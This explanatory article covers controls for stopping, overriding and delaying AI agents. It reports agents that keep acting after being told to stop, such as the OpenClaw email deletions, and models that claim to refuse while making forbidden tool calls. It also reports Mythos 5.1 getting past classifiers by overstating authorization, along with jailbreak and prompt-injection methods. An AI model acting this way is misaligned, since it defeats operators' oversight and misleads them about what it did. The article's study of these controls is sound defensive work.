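# Halting, overriding and delaying autonomous AI agents

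## How an agent acts, and the three controls over it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a company's payment software, with limited human supervision. Because nobody approves every step, the people responsible for an agent need ways to intervene while it runs. They can halt it, which ends or pauses the run. They can override it by replacing, blocking or reversing one decision, which may leave the agent running. They can also impose a cooldown, a period in which the agent may not act, may act only at a limited rate, or must wait before an action takes effect.

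These controls are necessary because agents have access to tools. Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how dangerous systems come to a stop, that an agent "does not merely describe an action but takes it". If a chatbot gives the wrong bank account number, the reader may still catch the mistake, but an agent that makes the same mistake with access to the bank has already sent the money.

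### The agent loop

Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called the harness runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and starting again, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent.

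Suppose a company gives an agent 240 supplier invoices to pay. Each is for $2,000, so the total is $480,000, and the agent pays one every 15 seconds, which would take it an hour. The first 90 payments are correct. From the 91st on, the agent uses corrupted account numbers that happen to belong to strangers. Payment 91 goes through these steps:

1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of the tools it may use and a record of the run so far.
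2. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool and gives the invoice, the amount and the (wrong) account number.
3. The harness passes the request to the bank, together with a credential: a password, key or token that lets the agent use the company's account.
4. The bank moves $2,000.
5. The bank's confirmation returns through the harness to the model as text, and the model asks for payment 92.

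Nothing in this cycle exposes the error, because the bank confirms payment 91 just as it confirmed payment 90. By the end of the hour, 150 payments totaling $300,000 have gone to the wrong people.

Control is possible between the second step and the third. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model supplies a tool's name and arguments, the developer's code runs the operation, and the cycle repeats as long as the model's replies are marked as tool requests. The request for payment 91 is only text until the code acts on it, so ordinary software can drop it, change it or hold it for an hour, whatever the model writes next.

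That holds only if the people who want the control own the software. Some tools run on the model provider's servers. For web search and code execution, Anthropic runs an internal loop in which one customer request can set off several searches or programs before any reply comes back. The customer's application takes no part in this loop, so the customer cannot inspect each call separately. The loop pauses and returns control if it reaches its limit on rounds. In most tool use, however, the customer's code runs the tool, and this would normally include a payment tool.

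It also matters where the credential is stored. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the credentials and any code the model wrote in a single container, a sealed-off computing environment. An attacker who planted instructions in material the agent was reading (prompt injection) only had to get the model to look around its own environment to obtain the credentials. The attacker could then use them to open new sessions without the old restrictions. Anthropic later moved the credentials into a vault. When the model calls an outside service, a separate proxy now fetches the credential and makes the call, so neither the harness nor the model's code ever holds it.

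The weakness of the old design matters as much for accidents as for attacks. If the model can reach the bank credential, code it writes can call the bank directly, and a check in the harness will miss the payment. A dependable control therefore needs a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent that every tool call must pass through, and the credential must be reachable only through that gateway.

### What each control changes and what it needs

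Once a halt takes effect, the agent makes no more tool calls, either permanently or until somebody restarts it. A halt requires at least a stop path outside the agent that works whatever the model produces. Shutting down the loop or withdrawing the credential meets this requirement, and a halt can also act at several other places in the system. Typing "stop" into the conversation is not enough, because the word reaches the model as more text and its effect depends on what the model does with it. In the invoice case, an accountant notices a strange account number just after payment 100 and halts the agent. The halt does not recover the ten wrong payments already sent, which total $20,000. It prevents another $280,000 from going astray, but the remaining 140 invoices must be paid some other way.

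An override changes one decision. It requires a point at which a pending action can wait while a person or another program examines it and replaces it. Many products already have such a point. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let users always allow an action, require approval for it or block it, and gives the example of an expense-filing agent whose harness forbids it to submit anything without the user's confirmation. (Overriding an action after the event, called a reversal, requires an outside system that can undo it.) In the invoice example, the gateway holds payment 91, a clerk replaces the account number with the one in the supplier file, and the $2,000 goes to the right account. The agent then moves on to payment 92, which is also wrong, because the clerk corrected only one payment and not the corrupted data behind it.

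A cooldown lets the decision stand and the run continue, but it delays the effect or slows the actions. The agent must not be able to reset the clock. The model may ignore an instruction in the prompt to wait an hour, and the agent may be able to rewrite a timer stored in its own workspace. A waiting period enforced by the gateway or the bank avoids both problems. Suppose the bank holds every payment for an hour. All 240 payments are in the queue 15 seconds before the first one leaves, and the first wrong one does not leave until 82 and a half minutes after the start. If nobody checks the queue while the payments wait, the strangers still receive the $300,000, an hour later than they would have without the cooldown.

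These definitions sort interventions by their effect, and other authors use finer categories. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) presents a design for checking what business agents do as they work. Tallam argues that the usual choice between allowing and denying a request is too coarse for agents, and replaces it with six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Pausing is a halt, and deferring an action until some condition holds is a form of cooldown. Modifying a request and rolling back its effect are overrides, and many overrides begin with escalation to a person. Narrowing fits none of the three controls well, because it limits what the agent may do from then on without changing a single decision or the run as a whole. In practice, it often serves as a milder substitute for a halt. For instance,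 an accountant could withdraw the payment tool and let the agent go on reading and sorting invoices.

All three controls act on the agent from outside, unlike a refusal, in which the model itself declines a request.

### The emergency stop and the dead man's switch

Engineers worked out much of this for machines long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override every other operation of the machine. The stop must then hold until a person deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

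The rule about holding has a direct counterpart in software. In the hosted service that Anthropic describes, the record of a session is stored outside the harness, so if a harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last recorded event. This makes the service reliable, but a stop that only killed the harness process could be treated as another crash, and the run might resume at the next invoice, so a halt has to mark the run itself as over.

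Another of the standard's requirements is harder to apply to agents. ISO requires an emergency stop to be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. This is achievable on many machines because a machine is usually safer when it is stationary. But interrupting an agent between two related actions may leave problems behind, so the person at the button may have good reason to hesitate. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards and forbids using it to replace them.

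A stop button also works only if somebody presses it. Perez describes two accidents in 2026 on an escalator at a transit station near Boston. The equipment was adequate both times, but people were much slower to use it in the first accident. That February, a man fell at the foot of the escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button beside them. An employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

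The dead man's switch deals with this by making stopping the default. The operator of a train or lawnmower must keep holding a handle or pressing a pedal, and the machine stops when they let go. Railways had applied the same principle to signals. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required a driver to stop when the train's wheels set off a small warning charge on the rail. The absence of any further signal "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal", so drivers could not take a breakdown in communication as permission to go on.

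Simple versions of the switch can fail to trigger when they are needed. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a fatal heart attack, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Modern locomotives therefore carry an alerter, which the driver must keep resetting through some activity, such as moving the throttle or sounding the horn. If the driver does nothing for a set interval, an alarm sounds, and if the driver doesn't respond to the alarm, the brakes come on. The US federal rule, in FindLaw's text of January 2025, sets the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds, with a separate range for trains below 20 mph. That is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in both cases, so the formula in effect sets how far a train can travel without driver activity before the alarm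 sounds.

The same reasoning determines how often a supervisor must check in on an agent. If the company in the invoice case will accept at most $20,000 in unsupervised payments, that is ten payments, and the gateway should stop releasing money whenever a supervisor has been silent for 150 seconds. If the agent paid one invoice a second, the supervisor would have to check in every ten seconds, and no one could do that attentively for long. The company would then have to slow the agent down or have software supervise it.

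### Using the three together

Slowing the agent is often the first step, because it requires less foresight than the other controls and no theory of what will go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, observes that a kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often not possible for agents in unfamiliar situations. It adds that rollback, which restores a system to an earlier recorded state, requires a well-defined safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none. These limits are a reason for caution about relying on either control alone. An hour's hold on payments covers corrupted account numbers, duplicate invoices and errors nobody has thought of. The drawback is that every correct payment is also an hour late, which suppliers would hardly notice but a trading desk could not accept.

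The delay gives people time to act. Automatic checks barely need it, since each decision took less than ten microseconds in a test version of the core of Tallam's design. But a clerk may need a minute to find the right account number in a supplier file, and without a hold, the agent makes four payments in that time.

Even with the hour's hold, overrides alone may not be enough. Suppose the clerk spots the problem half an hour into the run, when 120 payments are in the queue and 30 of them are wrong. The clerk corrects one a minute while the agent keeps running. The last wrong payment leaves the bank just before the two-hour mark. By then the clerk has corrected at most 89 of the 150 wrong payments, and at least $122,000 has gone to strangers. If the clerk halts the agent first, only the 30 wrong payments already in the queue need correcting. The clerk finishes an hour after the run began,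 more than twenty minutes before the first wrong payment was due to leave, and no money is lost.

Without the hold, $60,000 would already have gone out by the time the agent was halted. With the hold but without the clerk, the halt would have stopped the agent but not the queued payments, and the bank would still have released all 30 to the wrong accounts on schedule.

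## How these controls differ from a model refusing a request

Models learn to refuse in training, when developers give them harmful requests and reward replies that decline. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present wherever the model runs and doesn't depend on a gateway, human reviewer or stop button.

That gives refusal an advantage over all three outside controls. Suppose an employee tells the invoice agent to send all 240 payments to accounts he controls and label them as supplier invoices. If the model refuses, no money moves. When the accountant halted the faulty run after payment 100, $20,000 had already gone out. A stop button might not help against the dishonest employee, since he may be in charge of it.

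### What a refusal can and cannot judge

Nothing in the faulty invoice run would prompt the model to refuse. Paying suppliers is a legitimate task, and each of the 150 wrong payments has an invoice, an amount of $2,000 and an account number, just like the 90 correct ones. Only comparing the account number with the supplier file would reveal the error, and the model has no particular reason to do that. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers the same problem in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software as a person would and can do serious damage while following harmless instructions.

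When a model refuses, it has usually evaluated a request, whereas software outside the agent can evaluate a series of actions. For instance, after payment 93, a check at the gateway could flag three payments in a row to accounts the company had never paid before.

Refusals usually come before the work starts, but the harness calls the model again at every step, so the model can also refuse partway. If it declined to make payment 101, the company would be in the same position as after the accountant's halt. But the refusal would be less durable, because it applies to only one reply. The user can rephrase the request or open a new session, whereas a properly built halt holds until somebody deliberately lifts it.

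A model can also be deceived, because it often cannot check what people tell it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5. If a message tells the invoice agent that the finance director has approved a payment, the model has to decide whether to believe it. A gateway can look for the approval in the company's own records and hold the payment if it finds none. The gateway can also be wrong, for example if the records are out of date, but a persuasive message to the model does not affect the gateway's check.

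### How much refusal carries over from chat to agents

Models that refuse harmful requests in conversation may comply when they have tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Tests of newer models have also found large gaps between their behavior in chat and their behavior with tools.

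Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured how often agents complete harmful web tasks when no external control stops them. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, mainly tests whether text on a web page can halt somebody else's agent, but they also ran it without such text. The agents worked on sandboxed websites and received 550 harmful prompts for tasks such as collecting personal data, harassing people and scanning a site for weaknesses. GPT-5.2 completed 37.8% of the tasks, Qwen3.6-35B 60.5%, Grok-4.3 92.7% and Gemma4-31B 99.5%. The models refused the rest, which for GPT-5.2 was 62.2%.

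These figures measure refusal under attack, because Lee and colleagues reworded every request using one of ten jailbreak patterns, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's training. In one prompt, a supposed wedding planner was desperate for vendors' contact details. They reworded the requests partly because leading models refused the more blatant ones before visiting a page. The percentages also count runs that continued to the end, whether or not the attempted harm succeeded. An "uncensored" version of a Qwen model, which somebody had altered to remove its safety training, never refused on its own. Anyone who can modify a model's weights can therefore remove its refusals, but a gateway that somebody else controls would still work.

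Because of the jailbreaks, KILLBENCH cannot show how much the tools themselves weaken refusal. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect by giving eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under different conditions. In plain chat, the models had no tools. In another condition, they could see the relevant tools but were told to answer in words, and in the last they were told to act.

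| Model | Refusal in chat | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |

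Every model refused less often once the tools were visible. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference. Refusal rates in chat were also a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. The two Qwen models refused almost equally often in chat, but the larger one refused far less often than the smaller one when told to act.

When the models had tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still read from their internal activity whether a request was harmful, but that signal had to be much stronger before the models refused. An automated attack that searches for text to break refusals also worked more easily in the tool setting. If this is right, teaching a model to recognize more kinds of harm will not by itself make it refuse as reliably with tools as without them. The training also has to connect that recognition to the decision to act.

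*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call on a matching request with tools. The rate ranged from 10% to 52% across five open-weight models. Unsafe calls included those that left a required authorization field empty or filled it with something like "skip_approval". Command R 7B had the lowest rate, partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though every such call was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

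A model can refuse a request in its reply and still act on it in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found cases in all six where the model made a forbidden call and then declined the request in its final message. Someone who read only the messages would have thought the model had refused. In one example, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried patient records and exported a document. When the models were given explicit safety instructions, 219 such cases remained. The scoring was strict, since it counted any call to a data tool as forbidden in four of the six domains.

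The same experiment compared refusal directly with an outside control. In some runs, software blocked the forbidden calls and returned a denial message. All six models leaked less private information in these runs, but they attempted forbidden calls just as often as before, so the blocking reduced leaks without making the models more likely to refuse.

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small, so the percentages are not estimates for the strongest commercial agents. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but refusing every such request would not have stopped payment 91.

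### Classifiers, weaker models and questions

Some safeguards, such as classifiers, fall between refusal and outside control. A classifier is a separate program that checks what a model reads and writes and can cut off an answer partway through. The decision comes from outside the model, as with a halt, but the classifier looks for particular kinds of content and does not assess how the task is going. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology, none of which covers a mistake like a wrong account number.

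A classifier can still stop an agent. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. Suppose a chemical supplier's invoice triggers the biology classifier by mistake at payment 60. The first 59 payments stand, and the other 181 invoices wait until somebody notices. That could take a while, because the service returns the refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it.

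The cutoff also leaves the harness with a half-finished answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output and, if another model takes over, to drop any tool call that the first model wrote for the customer's software to run. A call to a tool on Anthropic's own servers stays in the record if it already has a result. So the classifier prevents the invoice agent from making payment 60 only if the harness discards the unfinished request.

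Other services divert a flagged request to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the older model lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic still does this with Fable 5.2. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app shows a notice and stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead, while developers who use the API must set up any diversion themselves.

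Diversion resembles Tallam's narrowing, since the run continues with less capability. In the invoice case, the weaker model would probably send payment 91 to the same wrong account. The switch can also surprise the user, because the checks cover files and search results as well as the user's words. It is not limited to rare, extreme requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

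With a visible switch, the people in charge at least know that something has happened. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on some requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, the company apologized and replaced the plan with a visible fallback, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

An agent may also choose to pause and ask a question, leaving a person to decide what happens next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what something was for before starting to make it. In the invoice case, a question at payment 91 would be as good as a perfectly timed halt, but the model would first have to notice the odd account number.

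A confirmation step in the harness does not depend on the model having doubts, but the step does have to work. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it reviewed, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases concern corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, which is separate from its willingness to refuse harmful requests.

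Refusing too often also causes problems. When a model wrongly refuses to pay an invoice, no money is lost, but the supplier isn't paid. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

### Two meanings of "circuit breaker"

The term "circuit breaker" can refer to a control outside the model or a safeguard inside it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) uses it for a training method that changes a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. Training pushes the patterns that lead to harmful output away from their original direction and keeps those for harmless text close to where they were. When the model starts to produce something harmful, the altered patterns disrupt the output, which tends to break off or turn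 into nonsense. This differs from an ordinary refusal, in which the model states that it will not help, but the safeguard is still inside the model, and an operator cannot switch it on during a run.

Acting on a model's internals can also be imprecise. Gupta and colleagues tested a different method from Zou's, in which they strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal while models were running. When they made it strong enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe tool calls, the models also stopped making many legitimate ones or produced worse output.

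In engineering and finance, a circuit breaker stops a process from outside. An electrical breaker cuts the current when it gets too high, and a software breaker stops sending requests to a service after too many have failed. A breaker at the payment gateway could end the invoice run after the bank returned three payments. It would not need access to the model's internal state, but it would need a sign that something was wrong. But the bank may not return any payments, because the corrupted account numbers belong to real people.

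## Where a running agent can be halted

An agent's payment request passes through several pieces of software on its way to the bank, and somebody can stop the run at each of them. The harness can discard the model's output instead of acting on it. Whoever controls the harness's server can end the process, and the company that serves the model can stop responding. Further along, the gateway can refuse the call, and the bank can reject the credential. Different organizations often control these points, and Perez warns that a stop at one may leave the activity running at another. Perez proposes a legal duty to keep the ability to stop the activity at every point.

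People should be able to pause, redirect, stop or reverse an agent at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls they use. This property is usually called interruptibility.

### Telling the agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. Instead, it began deleting messages in bulk. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" (Fortune, 2026). From the phone she could only send the agent instant messages, and Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. The deletions ended when she terminated the program on the Mac mini, where the agent was running, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

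These accounts all rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the database entry says only that the agent tried to delete them. According to the entry, Yue said the agent ignored her first instruction because it was lost during context compaction, in which a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. Both that instruction and the order to stop were text that worked only if the model followed it, whereas ending the process did not depend on the model.

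*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often such a request succeeds. Agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and load when they received a notice to halt at once. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of 40 runs stopped. When the notice came at the end of a command's output, the agents never mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job, running about two and a half more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same setup with the notice in the command output.

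A further test with six models on a simulated task compared the request to stop with a stop built into the harness. The agents obeyed the request in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them Gemini's, and took 195 more actions after receiving it. When the harness searched each tool result for the request and ended the loop if it found one, all 120 runs stopped with no further action. Munirathinam points out that this result follows from the design, since the model never gets another turn. Newer models may obey more often, but an operator would have to test each one to find out.

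### What a stop in the harness can miss

The harness can stop a run by discarding the model's latest reply and requesting no more. It has to check whether it has been told to stop before every tool starts and before every new request to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the decisions harness builders face, notes that a harness that checks only once per step can still start a tool after being told to stop.

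A tool that is already running is harder to stop. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Joshi's own harness. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to its end and made its change. The program then exited with the success code.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found similar gaps in six widely used open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. Khan wrote small test programs that used no model and recorded exactly when a tool's action took effect. The table gives the result for each kind of stop.

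| Framework | Did an action take effect during an approval pause? | After cancellation? | After the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Asks for review only after the action | Yes | Yes, and it reported the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

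In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failures occurred with tools that ran on a separate thread. The framework cancelled the task that was waiting for the tool, but the thread kept running the tool. Khan also tried a tool that the framework could interrupt in three of the five, and it stopped cleanly each time. OpenAI's library rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot cancel, so a developer learns of the problem before relying on the limit.

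The approval pause does not stop other actions in the same step. Suppose one step of the invoice agent's work includes a payment that needs approval and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the clerk is still considering the payment. The clerk could not prevent this by deciding faster, because the email is sent before the framework returns control to anyone. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, and all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did.

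How often this happens depends on the model and the task. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to expose the problem, GPT-4o combined a sensitive call with another call in about 14% of runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap did not appear.

### Ending the server process or the model service

Killing the process is less selective than cancelling a task but often works better. When Joshi killed the harness's engine instead of pressing Ctrl-C, the 30-second command stopped too in all three trials. But the bank will still carry out any payment it has already accepted. The company can kill the process directly if it owns the server, but if the agent runs on a hosted service, it has to use whatever stop command the provider offers.

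A run can also be stopped at the service that runs the model. If that service stops responding after payment 100, the harness gets an error when it requests the next step, and without new output from the model it has no payment to make. This halt can't recall a request the model has already issued, and a harness that switches to a backup model may carry on. Joshi lists a related bug, in which a person presses stop during such a switch and the harness treats the stop as another failure.

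An operator can cut off one agent by revoking the key it uses to reach the model, if each agent has its own key. The provider can withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic did so on June 12, 2026, when a US government directive barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide and did not finish restoring Fable 5 until July 1.

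### What a gateway checks

After a halt at the gateway, the model can keep producing requests, and the company may keep paying for them, but none reaches the bank. The operator controls the gateway, and a bug in the harness cannot disable it. Khan built a gateway called SoundGate and placed it between the six frameworks and the actions their tools take. It blocked every failure in the tests that applied to each framework and added about a millisecond to each change. This result holds only if no action can bypass the gateway.

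Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a fuller design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely. Combined with some precautions from other proposals, it would handle payment 101 as follows:

1. The gateway identifies the agent from its access token. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed login scheme for agents, the service that issues the token first checks that the agent's credential is still valid, that the request answers a fresh challenge and that a usage counter has risen. A counter that has not risen suggests that somebody has copied the credential.
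2. The gateway looks for a halt on this session, this agent or the whole fleet.
3. It compares the tool and its arguments with the company's policy. The arguments matter because a permitted tool can do harm with the wrong ones, as when the payment tool receives a stranger's account number.
4. If the payment needs approval, the gateway holds it. The approval covers this exact call and expires after a time, so nobody can reuse it for another payment.
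5. The gateway looks for a halt again, because one may have arrived during the wait. Joshi describes a late click on "Allow" that runs a step after the person has stopped the agent.
6. It logs the payment, attaches the bank credential and sends the request.

The final check for a halt and the sending of the payment request should be a single indivisible operation. Otherwise, a halt that arrives between them will not stop that payment.

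If the gateway cannot complete a check, it should block the call, which engineers call failing closed. If it let payments through whenever it couldn't read the list of halts, a halted agent could keep paying during an outage. But failing closed also means that a fault in the gateway stops legitimate work. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design that uses a language model as part of the check and denies every tool call on the system while that model is unavailable. Calls also have to queue for the model, which limits one version to about 2.8 calls a second, enough for about 40 invoice agents making four payments a minute each. Failing closed doesn't help if the check runs normally but gives a confident wrong answer.

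It makes sense for some controls to fail open, meaning that operations proceed if the control breaks. Munirathinam's tool for posting halt notices on Kubernetes does this so that it can never freeze a whole cluster. Failing open suits an advisory notice but would be a poor choice for the only check between an agent and a bank account.

### Withdrawing the credential

In the invoice case, one credential identifies the agent to the gateway and another gives access to the company's bank account. Revoking the agent's credential stops that agent. Revoking the bank credential stops the agent even if it has found a way around the gateway, but it also stops every other program that uses the same account.

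Podala Narasimha argues that revoking an agent's identity is enough to stop it, even if its process keeps running, because every action must pass a checkpoint that would reject it after the revocation. The paper reports no measurements, and the argument depends on the revocation reaching every checkpoint. Large systems often have many checkpoints, each of which stores recent permissions to save time, so some could keep accepting the agent's actions after its identity is revoked.

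Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when some gateways don't receive a revocation. They set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud and two relay servers, each of which passed revocations to four gateways. They blocked the link between one relay and its gateways. That relay accepted the revocation, saved it and reported success, but its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 across the experiment. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. About half the calls got through because half the gateways were cut off, so the share does not predict how often revocation fails elsewhere. Once the relay could reach its gateways again, they blocked every call.

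Liu and colleagues also tested this with a live agent that could react to refusals. Where revocation worked, the gateways denied all 31 calls that the agent then made. Where it reached only the relays, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. They conclude that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check shows no further effects. For the invoice agent, that check is the bank's list of transactions.

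*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires revocation to take effect immediately on every endpoint, but this can't be enforced on an unreachable gateway. For routine key rotation, in which a new key replaces an old one, the specification recommends keeping both keys valid for a while to avoid downtime. Rotating a key this way in an emergency does not stop the agent, because the old key still works during the overlap.

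Rotating a credential does stop a running program if the old and new credentials are never valid at the same time. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across phones and servers, reports a test that replaced the credential on the server while an Android client still held the old one. The client completed none of six queued commands in about ten seconds, compared with all six when the old credential stayed valid. The commands remained in the queue, and the test kept tracking them after the client was reconnected with a new credential. A company that halts an agent this way should clear the queue before it issues a new credential.

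### A credential that expires unless somebody renews it

A revocation order may never arrive, so a safer design gives the agent a credential that soon expires and stops renewing it when the agent should halt. This is the dead man's switch applied to access rights. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a version for agents that start other agents, known as sub-agents:

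1. The parent agent creates a key for each sub-agent and issues a credential tied to the parent's own signing key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat, a short message that identifies the current ten-second interval.
3. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service verifies the signatures and checks the age of the heartbeat against its own clock. It already has the parent's public key, so it doesn't need to contact a central server.
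5. To halt the group, the operator shuts down the parent. The heartbeats cease, and once the last one is too old, every service turns the sub-agents away.

A sub-agent can keep its access for at most the permitted age of a heartbeat, plus one heartbeat interval and any clock error. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, Deochake puts the worst case at 40 seconds. Access tokens under OAuth, the common standard for granting software access to an account, typically last 15 to 60 minutes. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the calculated limit. The scheme lengthened tool calls by less than 1%.

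The scheme has two weaknesses. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake keeps the key in protected hardware. A network fault that delays heartbeats looks the same as a halt and can interrupt agents that are working properly.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any expiring credential. Suppose the operator stops renewals at time *t*, when the newest credential has *R* seconds of life left. The agent cannot start a call after *t* + *R*. If the longest call takes *D* seconds, the last action ends no later than *t* + *R* + *D*. Stop latency, the time from the trigger to the agent's last action, also includes the *d* seconds that somebody takes to stop the renewals:

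stop latency ≤ *d* + *R* + *D*

This holds if the service checks the credential at the start of every call and no call queues a job to run later. Any clock error adds to *R*. Deochake's 40 seconds corresponds to *R*, so a slow call could finish somewhat after that 40 seconds.

In the invoice case, the accountant notices the strange account number just after payment 100. Suppose the accountant takes 15 seconds to stop renewals, the credential then has 40 seconds left, and each call to the bank takes 5 seconds. The stop latency is at most 60 seconds. In that time, four more payments go through and misdirect another $8,000. The last starts just before the credential expires and finishes about a minute after the trigger.

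A one-hour token issued at the start of the run would still have 35 minutes left. If nobody could revoke it, that would be long enough for all 140 remaining payments.

Halting an agent at a working gateway is faster than waiting for its credential to expire. If the accountant needs the same 15 seconds to place a halt at the gateway, *R* falls to zero and the limit is 20 seconds, so only payment 101 gets through. Expiry is more useful as a fallback when the order to stop never reaches the gateway, which is the case Liu and colleagues tested.

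### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Suppose by payment 100 the invoice agent has handed part of the work to a sub-agent and scheduled some payments with the bank for that evening. Ending the original process does not stop the sub-agent or the scheduled payments. A halt therefore has to cover everything the run has started or scheduled.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that an agent has been halted can mislead an operator. In their example, the operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. But the agent has already placed a message in a queue, and a worker on another machine later acts on it. The confirmation means only that a service has accepted the request to cancel, and the exit means only that one process has ended. Revoking the token does not necessarily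 revoke other credentials that the agent created with it.

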